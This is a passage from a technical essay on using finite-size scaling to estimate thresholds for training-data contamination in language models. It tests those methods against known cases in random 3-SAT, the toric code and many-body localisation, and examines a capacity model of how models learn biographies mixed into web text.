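For the fluctuation test, Bi and colleagues compared two formulas for the height of the peak in the variance of m. One is a power of p, which grows without limit. The other is proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off, as the peak height would at a crossover. They scored the formulas with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines closeness of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. A lower AIC is better, and researchers usually treat a difference above 10 as strong evidence for the formula with the lower score.

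Both formulas have two parameters, so the AIC penalties cancel and the difference in AIC is n ln(SS₂/SS₁), where n is the number of peaks and SS₁ and SS₂ are the sums of squared errors for the power law and the levelling formula. If each prime contributes one peak, the levelling formula's squared error was 2.4 times the power law's in the main sweep, where the AIC difference was 11.4, and about 16 times in the denser sweep, where the difference was 16.8.

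This is good evidence against that formula but weaker evidence against crossovers in general, because 1 − e^(−bp) cannot grow faster than in proportion to p. Suppose the peak is instead proportional to p²/(p² + 500²), which also levels off. It would grow 4.7-fold between p = 149 and p = 397, while the tested formula can grow at most 2.7-fold. The power law would then fit better than the tested formula, even though the change is a crossover. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one simple alternative.

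Their definition of susceptibility is also a problem. They multiplied the variance of m by the number of seeds, which is always 50, instead of by system size. In the general scaling form, the variance at the threshold is proportional to N^(−2β/ν), so without the size factor it shrinks or stays constant as the system grows. The peak in their data can therefore grow only if the variance itself grows. Since m is a logarithm with no practical upper limit, that growth may simply come from larger tasks producing more extreme values.

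#### A jump or a continuous change

The type of transition remained unresolved. At a discontinuous transition, some runs are in one state and some in the other, so the distribution of m has two peaks and U has a negative minimum. In the denser sweep, U had a negative minimum for each of the two largest primes, but the distributions of m had only one peak.

A few unusual runs can make U negative even when there is no transition. If 49 runs have m = 1 and one has m = 4, U is −0.20. If that one run has m = 5 instead, U is −1.05.

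*Ashkin-Teller criticality and pseudo first-order behavior in a frustrated Ising model* (2011) found negative minima in models whose transitions are known to be continuous, and argued that an earlier claim of a discontinuous transition had misread such a minimum. A minimum indicates a discontinuous transition only if it keeps deepening in proportion to the system's volume, as *Hilbert Space Fragmentation and Ashkin-Teller Criticality in Fluctuation Coupled Ising Models* (2019) notes. In *The SU(N) Heisenberg model on the square lattice* (2008), a slight dip stopped deepening at about 28 sites on a side, and the transition was almost certainly continuous.

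In a contamination experiment, a continuous decline would give some warning as ε approaches the limit, but a jump may give none.

### What the spread between seeds measures

In a simulated magnet, ⟨m²⟩ is an average over the states the magnet passes through in thermal equilibrium. In a training experiment, it is an average over separate runs, which have not reached equilibrium and may have got stuck in different places. The spread between seeds still shows how reliable a training recipe is and whether its runs split into successes and failures. An experimenter can also check how this spread changes with size without assuming equilibrium.

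To find out how strongly a model's performance responds to contamination, the experimenter has to change ε slightly and measure the result. The spread between seeds cannot be used to infer this response. In a magnet at equilibrium, the variance of the magnetisation is proportional to how strongly its average responds to a weak magnetic field, but no such law holds for training runs in general.

The spread also depends on what each seed changes. In Bi and colleagues' experiment, all 50 seeds at a given p and f used the same training questions, so the spread came only from the starting weights and the order of training.

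*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed both the training questions and the starting weights in each of 30 runs. It compares the choice of questions to frozen disorder, such as impurities in a magnet, which differ between samples but stay fixed within each one. The spread across runs includes variation from both the questions and the starting weights, and the two effects can't be separated.

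A contamination experiment could separate the effect of the data from the effect of the starting point by making ten random choices of contaminated examples and training from five starting points on each. Differences between the ten group averages would mostly reflect the choice of examples, and differences within each group would reflect the starting point. Suppose the choice of examples typically shifts the threshold by 0.01. Training from 50 starting points on a single choice would leave that error at 0.01, while averaging over ten choices would reduce it to about 0.003.

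### Predicting sizes left out of the fit

The denser sweep by Bi and colleagues included two primes, 307 and 397, larger than any in the main sweep, so it was a partial test of prediction. The results confirmed that the curves cross and that fluctuations grow. But the main sweep had suggested that the minimum of U would be near zero for large p, and the new estimate of −0.67 is about 3.5 combined standard errors lower.

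Chen and colleagues, who also studied grokking in modular addition with training time as the control variable, tested a prediction more directly. They used networks trained at p = 97 alone to estimate how the interactions between neurons change when neighbouring neurons are merged into pairs, which gave ν = 1.444. They then trained 350 more networks at seven values of p. The accuracy curves collapsed best at ν = 1.50, and the times at which runs reached 50% accuracy gave ν = 1.39.

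That is close agreement for an exponent that came from a different kind of measurement. However, they centred the curve for each p on its own average transition time before rescaling it, so the collapse tested how fast the transition narrows and could not show whether its position was predictable. The position matters more to a developer who wants to know ε_c for a larger model.

A useful prediction must also differ from the one a rival formula gives. Pan and colleagues switched off neurons in digit-recognising networks. For those networks, going from 60,000 to 600,000 training images would narrow the transition by 25% under the ordinary form with ν = 8 and by 21% under the logarithmic form with σ = 0.8, so even ten times as much data would barely distinguish the two forms.

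### When a collapse looks good but fits badly

The pruning study shows why a collapse needs a numerical test as well as a plot. Pan and colleagues merged the rescaled points from all sizes into one sequence and compared each point with a straight line between its neighbours. They then calculated the reduced chi-squared,

χ²_red = (1/K) Σ (distance from the line / expected error)²,

where K is the number of points minus the number of fitted parameters. Like the measure S, it should be about 1 for a good collapse. Pan and colleagues repeated the fit for networks trained with 10–50% of their neurons randomly switched off at each training step.

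| Neurons off during training | Critical share off during testing | χ²_red, logarithmic form | χ²_red, ordinary form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 ± 0.02 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| 20% | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 115 | 114 |
| 30% | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 184 | 185 |
| 40% | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 106 | 106 |
| 50% | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 188 | 181 |

The square root of each reduced chi-squared value gives the typical miss in standard errors, which ranges from about 5 to 14, too large for chance to explain. *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared* (Andrae, Schulze-Hartung and Melchior, 2010) shows that the value for a true model varies by about √(2/K), which is only 0.14 for K = 100. The paper also notes that K is uncertain when a formula is nonlinear in its parameters, as this one is. But using K = 80 instead of 98 would change the value of 26.6 by only about a fifth, so chance still could not explain it.

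A bad value alone does not rule out a threshold. The scaling formula may need corrections for small sizes, the error bars may be too small, or the points may be too far apart for linear interpolation. Pan and colleagues attribute the worst values to the critical share moving close to 1, leaving few measurements above it. But until someone identifies the cause, the collapse is not good evidence for either formula. Pan and colleagues describe the logarithmic form as slightly better on average, but the five values in the table average 124 for that form and 123 for the ordinary one.

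The error bars on the critical share have a similar weakness. They cover all parameter values for which χ²_red is at most 1.3 times its minimum. Pan and colleagues chose this cutoff as a working rule, so the probability that the error bars contain the true threshold is unknown.

A plot can hide these misfits when its axis range is much larger than the standard error. If the standard error is 0.002, a miss of five standard errors is only 0.01, which is invisible on an axis from 0 to 5. The misfit might not matter in practice at the sizes measured, but it could grow in an extrapolation to a much larger system.

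Whether the curves cross also depends on the measure. The loss curves for different numbers of training images crossed clearly, but the accuracy curves did not, because they levelled off near the 10% expected from guessing. The loss curves may cross because networks trained on more images are more confident, so their mistakes raise the loss more once too many neurons are off.

A very low reduced chi-squared is also a warning sign. Bi and colleagues got a value below 0.01 when they tried a data collapse, meaning a typical point was less than a tenth of its error bar from the common curve. They took this as a sign of overfitting or too narrow a range of sizes. Oversized error bars can also lower the value. With 50 seeds, for example, using the standard deviation between runs instead of the standard error of the mean would lower it from 1 to 0.02.

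### How free parameters produce a collapse

Any two curves that cross can be made to collapse near the crossing, whatever caused it. Both are nearly straight lines there, so the experimenter can choose ε_c to match their positions and ν to match their slopes. A third model size provides a real test, because its curve has to pass through the same point with a slope that fits the same ν.

A test that uses many sizes is still weak if their range is narrow. If the slopes grow as ln N, they increase by 19% between 10,000 and 60,000 examples. A power law with ν ≈ 10 gives the same increase, and the two formulas differ by only 0.4% at 30,000 examples. It is even easier to make the curves agree if each can have its own horizontal shift, or if β/ν is added to rescale the heights.

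A fit can also look good because its parameters have taken meaningless values. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the increase in similarity between attention heads in 50 training runs. The median R², the share of the variation that the curve explains, was 0.84. But in 16 of the runs, two parameters had enormous values with opposite signs that cancelled out, leaving a nearly flat line. When Verma limited the parameters to meaningful values, 34 fits remained, with a median R² of 0.63.

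One check is to fix some parameters at values from an independent source and see how much worse the fit gets. *Thermodynamic phase transitions in lattice spin systems with severe kinetic constraints* (2026) reports a reduced chi-squared of 1.02 with the threshold and two exponents free. Fixing the exponents at the values that theory gives for a known type of transition raised the reduced chi-squared only to 1.04. In a training experiment, one could estimate ν from the widths of the curves at the smaller sizes, leaving only ε_c to fit.

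Another check is to run the whole analysis on artificial data that have no threshold. The experimenter can generate these data from a smooth formula, such as the power laws Halder and colleagues found in language models, using the same sizes, contamination levels and noise as the real data. If many of the artificial data sets also show a shared crossing and an equally good collapse, the real result is not evidence of a threshold.

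## How small-system estimates have fared where the answer is known

Researchers have used finite-size scaling to estimate several thresholds that proofs, independent theory or larger computations later tested. The results range from an excellent estimate to one that was still rising after a decade of work.

### Random 3-SAT

A 3-SAT formula is a list of constraints, called clauses, on n true-or-false variables. Each clause specifies a value for each of three variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values meets every clause. Random formulas are almost always satisfiable when there are few clauses per variable and almost never when there are many. The ratio of clauses to variables is the control variable, n is the size variable, and the share of satisfiable formulas is the order parameter.

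*Critical behavior in the satisfiability of random Boolean expressions* (Kirkpatrick and Selman, 1994) located the satisfiability threshold by collapsing the curves for different numbers of variables, n. *What makes a phase transition?* (2010) reports their estimate as 4.15 ± 0.05 clauses per variable, with a transition width that shrinks as n^(−2/3), so ν = 1.5.

The best theoretical value is higher, at 4.26675 ± 0.00015, as quoted by Mu and Hoos in *Empirical Complexity of Random 3-SAT*. Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina calculated it in *Threshold Values of Random K-SAT from the Cavity Method*, using a technique from the physics of disordered magnets. The technique is not rigorous, but they conjecture that it is exact here. The first estimate was therefore too low by about 3%, more than twice its quoted error.

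Mathematicians have proved an upper bound close to this value. In *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, Vorobyev (2026) proved that formulas with 4.268 clauses per variable are almost never satisfiable when n is large. The best lower bound is only 3.52. Until 2026 nobody had proved that the threshold settles at a fixed ratio as n grows. In *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, Gamarnik (2026) explains the proofs, first by Carenini and soon afterwards by an OpenAI model.

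### Why ν cannot be below 2

Estimates of the exponent ν were further off than estimates of the threshold. Experiments had given values much lower than 2, but Wilson later proved in *On the critical exponents of random k-SAT* that ν is at least 2 for any fixed number of variables per clause, if it is well defined.

| Variables per clause | Measured ν | Proved ν |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 3 |
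| 3 | 1.5 ± 0.1 | at least 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 ± 0.05 | at least 2 |
| 5 | 1.10 ± 0.05 | at least 2 |
| 6 | 1.05 ± 0.05 | at least 2 |

With three or more variables per clause, the measured exponents miss the bound by 5 to 19 times their quoted errors.

The proof relies on clauses that cannot affect whether a formula is satisfiable, which Wilson calls bystanders. A clause is a bystander if one of its variables appears in no other clause, because setting that variable satisfies the clause without affecting the rest of the formula. In a random formula with m clauses, the number of non-bystanders varies randomly by an amount proportional to √m. Adding far fewer than √m clauses changes the formula much less than this random variation does, so it cannot take the probability of satisfiability from near one to near zero. With n variables, the transition must therefore span at least about √n clauses,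 or n^(−1/2) in the ratio of clauses to variables.

A similar limit applies to contaminated training data. If each of M examples is contaminated independently with probability ε, the contaminated share varies from one training set to the next with a standard deviation of √(ε(1−ε)/M). For 10,000 examples and ε near one half, this standard deviation is 0.005. Training sets drawn at ε = 0.500 and ε = 0.501 are then so alike that the chance of success can hardly differ between them. The width of the transition in ε therefore cannot shrink faster than M^(−1/2) as M grows, for any learner.

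If the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, ν must be at least 2 when size is measured in parameters. Rad and colleagues' equations for reinforcement learning with a noisy checker give ν = 1 only because they describe the average course of training and leave out random variation around it.

The argument fails if the experimenter fixes the exact number of contaminated examples. A majority voter with exactly ηn wrong copies switches from always right to always wrong when more than half the copies are wrong, so the width of the transition is about 1/n and ν = 1. Fixing the number removes a source of noise from the experiment, but the resulting ν does not apply to a corpus in which errors occur at random.

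Physicists call this limit the Harris bound. *Finite size scaling bounds on many-body localized phase transitions* (2015) recounts that Harris originally asked whether a transition in a pure material would survive added disorder, and that Chayes, Chayes, Fisher and Spencer extended his condition to transitions that disorder itself causes. In d dimensions, with size measured by the side length L, the bound requires ν ≥ 2/d. The number of sites is L^d, so the width again cannot shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of sites.

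There is now also an upper bound on ν for 3-SAT. *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability* (Zakharov, 2026) cites Carenini's proof that the transition spans at most about n^(5/6) clauses, which means that ν is at most 6.

### How a wrong exponent can fit

More data did not correct the exponent. *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT* (Lundow and Markström, 2017) tested formulas with up to 375 variables. It used four million formulas at sizes from 100 to 200, where earlier work had typically used a few thousand. The distance between the ratios at which 65% and 35% of formulas are satisfiable shrank as n^(−0.625). That corresponds to ν = 1.6, which Wilson's proof also rules out.

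The likely explanation is that the width has more than one part. For example, the formula

width = 5.0/n + 1.15/√n

stays within 1% of Lundow and Markström's fitted power law from 100 to 375 variables. Its true exponent is ν = 2, because the second term dominates when n is large. But its apparent rate of narrowing is n^(−0.65) at 100 variables, n^(−0.56) at 1,000 and n^(−0.52) at 10,000. Someone who collapsed curves from a few hundred variables would get a good fit with the wrong ν.

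Wilson's proof doesn't show at what size the narrowing must slow down. At 4.2 clauses per variable, only about one clause in 100,000 is a bystander, so the guaranteed minimum width is less than 1/3,000 of the widths Lundow and Markström measured. Their power law could continue to about 10³⁰ variables before contradicting the guarantee.

The crossing ratio was also still rising with system size. Lundow and Markström's figures imply that the curves for 100 and 200 variables cross at a ratio of 4.223, those for 125 and 250 at 4.235, and those for 150 and 300 at 4.243. Extrapolating from the first and last crossings gives a threshold of 4.28 in 1/n and 4.26 in 1/n². The theoretical value lies between these two estimates, so the choice of formula matters more than the sampling error.

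Following the 50% level seems to work better, but the resulting fit is unsafe to extrapolate. Crawford and Auton carried out the largest early experiments in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT* (1996). Mu and Hoos give Crawford and Auton's fit as a ratio of 4.258 + 58.26 n^(−5/3), which agrees to within 0.0006 with the values that Lundow and Markström later measured between 200 and 325 variables. However, Wilson's result implies that at most one success level can approach the threshold faster than n^(−1/2), and he found no reason to expect that level to be 50%.

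Lundow and Markström declined to estimate the threshold from these sizes. They argued only that it is at most 4.262 if the 50% level keeps falling as n grows, which nobody has proved. That would make the theoretical value slightly too high. The 50% level had already dropped below that value at 200 variables, so it would have to rise again for the theory to be correct. This could happen, because the crossings fell from a height of 62% for the first pair to 57% for the last, and if they settle below 50%, the 50% level must eventually approach the threshold from below.

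The version with two variables per clause shows how large the error can be. Its threshold is exactly 1, and *The Scaling Window of the 2-SAT Transition* gives a complete mathematical analysis of its finite-size scaling. Lundow and Markström fitted a quadratic in 1/n to the 50% level for n = 100 to 250 variables. The curve matched the data reasonably well but extrapolated to a threshold of 1.15. When they used up to about a million variables and the correct power, n^(−1/3), the fit gave 1.00.

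### The toric code

Quantum computers store information in qubits, and noise corrupts some of them. An error-correcting code spreads the information over many qubits so that a program can find and undo the damage. The simplest such code is to repeat an ordinary bit and take a majority vote.

In Kitaev's toric code, the qubits lie on the edges of a square grid whose opposite sides are joined to form a torus. Suppose noise flips each qubit with probability p. A check at each grid point shows whether an odd number of the four adjoining qubits have flipped. Neighbouring flips form chains, and the checks reveal only their ends. A program called a decoder then chooses a set of flips with the same ends and reverses them. The correction fails if the real and chosen flips together form a loop around the torus.

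The flip probability p is the control variable, the side length L is the size variable, and the share of failed corrections is the order parameter. A larger grid fails less often below the threshold, because a harmful loop has to be longer, and more often above it. Researchers estimate the threshold by simulating several grid sizes and finding where the failure curves cross.

A counting argument gives a rough value to compare with. The code has about half as many checks as qubits, and each check provides at most one bit of information. Describing which qubits have flipped takes

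−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per qubit, which reaches one half at p = 11.0%. This isn't a strict limit, because a decoder does not need to identify the exact flips, only a set that leads to a successful correction.

A physical model that matches the quantum memory provides a second comparison. *Random Z(2) Higgs Lattice Gauge Theory in Three Dimensions* (2009) describes how the memory works when this model is in its ordered phase and fails when the model is in its disordered phase. *Confinement-Higgs transition in a disordered gauge theory* uses this link to study the threshold. If the checks have no errors, the matching model is a two-dimensional magnet in which some interactions have the wrong sign. Simulations of this magnet put the threshold for the best possible decoder at about 10.9%, close to the counting estimate.

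A common decoder that chooses the smallest set of flips has a threshold of about 10.3%. The two figures differ because they belong to different decoders, not because of an error in the method. If the checks are wrong as often as the qubits, the same decoder's threshold drops to about 3%.

The toric code suits finite-size scaling unusually well. The noise follows the same rule at every size, and the grid's side length L can be doubled without changing anything else. Small grids take so little computation that a million trials are practical, which reduces the standard error of a 10% failure rate to 0.03 percentage points. The measured correlation-length exponent is about 1.5, above the Harris bound of 1 for two dimensions.

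### Many-body localisation

The third problem concerns a chain of L quantum spins, tiny magnets that interact with their neighbours. Each spin sits in a random magnetic field, whose typical strength is called the disorder. With weak disorder, energy spreads through the chain, which loses any trace of its starting state. With strong disorder, the chain appears to keep that trace indefinitely, which physicists call many-body localisation. They want to know the critical disorder that separates the two behaviours in an infinitely long chain.

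Exact calculations are possible only for short chains, because each extra spin doubles the number of possible states. *Chain breaking and Kosterlitz-Thouless scaling at the many-body localization transition* (Laflorencie, Lemarié and Macé, 2020) gives the typical limit as about 20 spins. Going from 12 to 24 spins multiplies the number of states by 4,096 but only doubles the length, which is the size variable in the scaling formula.

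Early collapses nevertheless looked good. *Many-body localization transition in a lattice model of interacting fermions* (2010) used sizes of 8, 10 and 12 in a related model. It calls the collapse "rather convincing" at the transition and on the localised side, with larger corrections to scaling on the other side. *Many-body localization edge in the random-field Heisenberg chain* (2014) reports a critical disorder of 3.09 ± 0.07 and ν = 0.77 ± 0.04 for the spin chain at one energy.

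Estimates of the critical disorder for many-body localization rose as researchers allowed for the effects of system size. *Eigenstate correlations around many-body localization transition* (2020) reviews the estimates for the middle of the energy range. Exact calculations with up to 22 and 24 spins gave 3.7–3.8. A later study found that the apparent value increased strongly with chain length and suggested 5–5.5 for an infinite chain. If the later estimate is right, the earlier one was 25–32% too low, an error many times larger than the error bars typical of such fits. The true value remains unknown, so the later estimate could also be too low.

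The exponent had been a problem from the start because ν = 0.77 is below the Harris bound for a chain, ν ≥ 2. *Finite size scaling bounds on many-body localized phase transitions* derives bounds of this type for the quantities that researchers usually measure. With ν = 0.77, doubling the length would narrow the transition to 41% of its previous width. Once the chains are long enough, the bound allows it to narrow to no less than 71%, so the rapid sharpening in short chains cannot continue.

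Physicists have disagreed about what to conclude. *Slow dynamics and strong finite-size effects in many-body localization* (2019) contrasts an early estimate of ν ≈ 0.7 with later estimates above 2 from other measurements. Laflorencie and colleagues note that most numerical studies violate the bound and that a fully consistent scaling theory is missing. *Scaling of many-body localization transitions* (2025) accepts the bound but argues that exponents measured in a "pre-critical" range of sizes may violate it. On this view, a low ν shows that the chains are too short for the scaling formula to apply, but it does not disprove the transition.

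Letting the threshold vary with system size can improve a collapse without determining its value for very large systems. *Finite-Size scaling analysis of many-body localization transition in quasi-periodic spin chains* (2021) studied chains in which the field follows a regular pattern that never repeats. The curves collapsed much better when the critical disorder could change with the chain length L. One of the formulas for this change was W₀ + W₁L. If W₁ is positive, this grows without limit, so taken literally, the fit has no fixed threshold.

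### The three cases compared

| | Random 3-SAT | Toric code | Many-body localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 100–375 variables in the main later study | Any grid size that the decoder can handle | Up to about 24 spins |
| Samples | Thousands at first, later millions | Millions are practical | Fewer as chains get longer |
| Measured ν | 1.5 | About 1.5 | 0.7–0.8 in early work |
| Harris-type bound on ν | At least 2 | At least 1 | At least 2 |
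| Error in the threshold | About 3% too low | About 0.1 percentage points from the counting estimate | 25–32% too low if the later estimate is right |

The number of samples does not explain the differences. Lundow and Markström had millions of formulas, and their 50% levels were accurate to about 0.0002 at most sizes, yet they could not determine the threshold to within 0.01. The toric code differs in that its exponent is consistent with the bound and independent theory gives nearly the same threshold.

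A wider range of sizes helps, but the range needed depends on the problem. Lundow and Markström's main 3-SAT data cover less than a fourfold range, and exact calculations on spin chains cover about a twofold range. The five smallest models in the training ladder described earlier cover a 16-fold range. Even a 16-fold range might be too narrow for a problem like 2-SAT, where the 50% level is still about 1% above the threshold with a million variables.

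### Warning signs at the time

The clearest warning in many-body localisation was the 2014 estimate of the exponent, 0.77, which is far below the Harris bound. Researchers had known about the bound long before then. The 2014 study also found a large drift in the crossings for one of its measures, although other measures collapsed well. The 2010 collapse had already shown larger corrections on one side of the transition.

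The warning for 3-SAT was less direct, because Wilson had not yet proved the bound for formulas with a fixed number of clauses. A standard argument already gave ν ≥ 2 if each possible clause appears independently at random, but people thought that fixing the number might allow a sharper transition. They did have good reason to distrust the smallest formulas, since *2+p-SAT*, a study of mixtures of two- and three-variable clauses, notes significant additional size effects when clauses are short.

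They could also have tested the method on 2-SAT, whose threshold Chvátal and Reed had proved in 1992 to be exactly 1 clause per variable. Fitting the 50% level over sizes similar to those in the 3-SAT experiments would have shown an error of about 15%.

Someone studying contaminated training data can make the same check before trusting an estimate of ε_c. The majority vote and the perceptron have exactly known thresholds, and a laptop can simulate either one with the same design as the real training runs. If the analysis misses the known threshold by more than its quoted error, the error bar on ε_c is also too small. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a language model may have larger corrections to scaling than these simple learners.

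## Extrapolating the threshold to a larger model

Finite-size scaling in its usual form assumes that the threshold approaches a fixed critical fraction, ε_c, as systems grow. If this holds for language models, the forecast for a large model is ε_c with a small correction, and it hardly matters whether that model is ten or a thousand times the size of the small ones. If the threshold instead keeps changing as models grow, the forecast depends on how fast it changes, and an error in that rate matters more the further one extrapolates.

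An experimenter can distinguish these cases by comparing curves from several model sizes. The curves cross if the threshold is fixed. If larger models tolerate more contamination, they do better at every contamination level, and their curves shift sideways without crossing.

### Learning biographies from mixed text

The main evidence for a moving threshold comes from the experiment, mentioned earlier, that mixed invented biographies with web text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on these mixtures. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and its wording changes each time it appears. The researchers counted a fact as known if the model completed a sentence about it with exactly the right answer.

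Biographies make up a fraction r of the training tokens, so the contamination fraction ε is 1 − r. The contamination is ordinary educational web text, which is unwanted only because it competes with the biographies for the model's capacity.

The table shows the accuracy of models with 70 million parameters after training on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies and three seeds. Random guessing would score 0.44%.

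| Share of biographies, r | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10–20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

When r is below about 25%, the model learns almost nothing, and more training barely helps. At r = 20%, Gu and colleagues trained a model for 16 times as long, so that it saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero. A power law fitted to higher values of r underestimated the training time needed to reach 40% accuracy at r = 25% by a factor of more than 2.9.

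The threshold also appeared when they fixed r and varied model size. Small models memorised almost nothing, but above a critical size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. The critical size was larger when biographies were rarer. They saw similar transitions in two reasoning tasks: calculating the slope of a line and finding the largest of 30 numbers.

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a threshold of the same kind in models with 163 million parameters. The models had to say which of two countries has the larger area. When task examples made up 0.01% of the training data, the models simply chose the country in a particular position in the question. At 0.1%, they learned to compare areas. This threshold is far lower than the one for the biographies, probably because the task needs facts about only 215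 countries and territories, so each fact appears often. The experiment used only one model size, so it could not show whether the threshold changes with model size.

### The capacity argument

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating a model as a store with a capacity of M bits. A well-trained model fills this space with whatever reduces its average loss most, so the biographies compete for space with everything the model could learn from web text.

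Let p be the frequency of each fact within the biographies. Storing one more bit about a fact reduces the loss on biographies by p. Biographies make up a share r of the mixture, so the total loss falls by

r p.

For web text, they assume that the loss falls with capacity as C + A/M^α. Spending one more bit on web text then reduces the web loss by αA/M^(α+1), the slope of that curve. Web text makes up 1 − r of the mixture, so the total loss falls by

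(1 − r) αA / M^(α+1).

The model starts to store biographies when a bit spent on them is worth more than the last bit spent on web text. Setting the two values equal gives the threshold,

r/(1 − r) = αA / (p M^(α+1)).

The left side is the odds of a biography token, meaning the number of biography tokens per token of web text. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text. The remaining patterns are less useful, so rarer facts become worth learning. The critical odds therefore fall as M^(−(α+1)).

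The formula also implies that a model can learn more facts if its training data contains fewer of them. With K biographies in equal proportions, p is proportional to 1/K, so halving K halves the critical odds. Gu and colleagues tested this on a 410-million-parameter model at r = 20%. With 1.28 million biographies, the model did no better than guessing. When they discarded half the biographies and repeated the rest twice as often, its accuracy rose to 37%.

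*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar rule from a different model, in which a network has room for N features and keeps the most useful ones. A feature's usefulness is its task's frequency multiplied by how much of the task it explains. The network keeps a rare feature only if it is more useful than the least useful common feature in the network. If the usefulness of the Nth common feature falls as a power of N, the critical frequency of a rare task falls as the same power.

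Huang and colleagues also trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, with examples of two artificial tasks inserted at fixed frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, partly because in small models, updates from ordinary text overwrote what the model had just learned about the rare task before the next examples arrived. When they bunched the examples into every hundredth batch, keeping the overall frequency the same, the models learned the task less well. The threshold can therefore depend on the spacing of the examples as well as their share of the training data, and the capacity formula leaves out spacing.

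### How fast the threshold moves

To measure the exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at very different frequencies, and mixed them into web text at r = 1%. For each model size, they found the most frequent group on which accuracy was below 80%, and used that group's frequency as the threshold. The threshold fell with model size M as M^(−1.152).

The theory links this exponent to the loss on web text. A separate fit to that loss gave α = 0.283, so the predicted exponent is 1 + α = 1.283. The two exponents agree well for values obtained from different measurements, but the difference still matters when extrapolating to much larger models.

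A similar pattern appeared in published models tested on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts of varying popularity. The monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page stood in for its frequency in training data. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, the popularity a fact needed for a model to know it generally fell as a power of model size, though the exponent varied between families. A fit to 30 models gave only a loose estimate of GPT-4's size, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

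### A forecast for a model 100 times larger

Suppose the threshold is r = 30% at 70 million parameters, where accuracy first clearly rises. The critical odds are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. For a model 100 times larger, with 7 billion parameters, the odds are divided by 100^1.152 = 201 under the measured exponent, which gives r = 0.21%. Under the predicted exponent, they are divided by 100^1.283 = 368, which gives r = 0.12%.

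| Parameters | Critical share of biographies, exponent 1.152 | Exponent 1.283 | Tolerable share of other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| 700 million | 2.9% | 2.2% | 97–98% |
| 7 billion | 0.21% | 0.12% | 99.8–99.9% |

The tolerable share of other text approaches 100% as models grow, and the number of biography tokens needed per token of web text falls at least tenfold at each step. Plotting the logarithm of the odds against the logarithm of model size shows this as a straight line. On an axis of ε, it could look like a fixed threshold with a shrinking correction, because the last step changes ε by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

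The forecast assumes that the large model learns from the same 320,000 biographies. If the number of biographies also grew a hundredfold, p would fall by a factor of 100 and the critical share would be 10–18%, so most of the predicted shift in the threshold would disappear.

The forecast also assumes ample training. With 20 tokens per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model trains on 140 billion tokens. At r = 0.21%, each biography would appear only about nine times. For the 70-million-parameter model at its threshold, each one appeared 300 times, and the larger model would need about 4.5 trillion tokens to match that. A real run could therefore fail to learn the biographies even above the forecast threshold.

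Gu and colleagues observed transitions in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but they trained these on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, with 20,000 and 10,000 biographies, respectively. The results therefore do not test a forecast for a fully trained model.

### Testing the law on its own data

The runs at 70 and 410 million parameters allow a better test, which Gu and colleagues did not report. The calculation below uses their published results.

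The larger models trained on 1.28 million biographies, four times as many as the smaller ones. This divides p by four, so the critical odds rise from 0.43 to 1.71. The larger models are also 5.86 times as large, which divides the odds by 7.7 with the measured exponent and by 9.7 with the predicted one. The forecast critical odds are therefore 0.22 and 0.18 respectively, or r = 18% and 15%.

The measured threshold was much higher than forecast. Accuracy was still at chance at r = 30% and reached 80% at r = 40%. Expressed as odds, the forecast threshold was too low by a factor of about two to four, for a less than sixfold increase in model size.

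Some further runs help locate the error. At r = 20%, a 410-million-parameter model failed with 800,000 biographies but learned most of them with 720,000. If the model size stays fixed and only the number of biographies changes, the formula predicts that 1.28 million biographies need r = 29–31%. This is at the lower edge of the measured range, so the dependence on p seems sound. The error more likely comes from the dependence on model size or the starting value of 30%.

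The starting value explains part of it. In the 70-million-parameter model, accuracy only begins to rise at r = 30% and then climbs gradually, while in the 410-million-parameter model the whole rise falls between two neighbouring test levels. It is fairer to compare the shares at which each model knows half of the facts. By interpolation, that share is 43% for the small model, which changes the forecast for the large one to 24–28%.

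This difference in steepness follows from the capacity argument. A model must lose increasingly valuable knowledge of web text to store more biographies, so the rise is more gradual when the biographies need a larger share of its capacity. The 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits. At two bits per parameter, an estimate that Gu and colleagues cite from earlier work, they need 10% of the small model's capacity, while the 1.28 million biographies need only 7% of the large model's.

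Differences in how often the models were trained on each biography may explain some of the remaining gap. All these runs used 32 billion tokens, so at r = 30% each biography appeared about 300 times in the small model's training but only 75 times in the large model's. At the original forecast of 18%, it would have appeared 45 times in the large model's training. Among the 410-million-parameter runs of this length, those with 75 or 80 appearances per biography failed and those with 89 or 100 succeeded. A minimum number of appearances would therefore fit these results as well as the capacity formula does.

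One longer run counts against that explanation. At r = 20%, Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on the 1.28 million biographies for four times as long. It saw each biography about 200 times and still learned almost nothing. The run does not rule out an effect of exposure, since the small model saw each biography 300 times and learning is very slow near the threshold.

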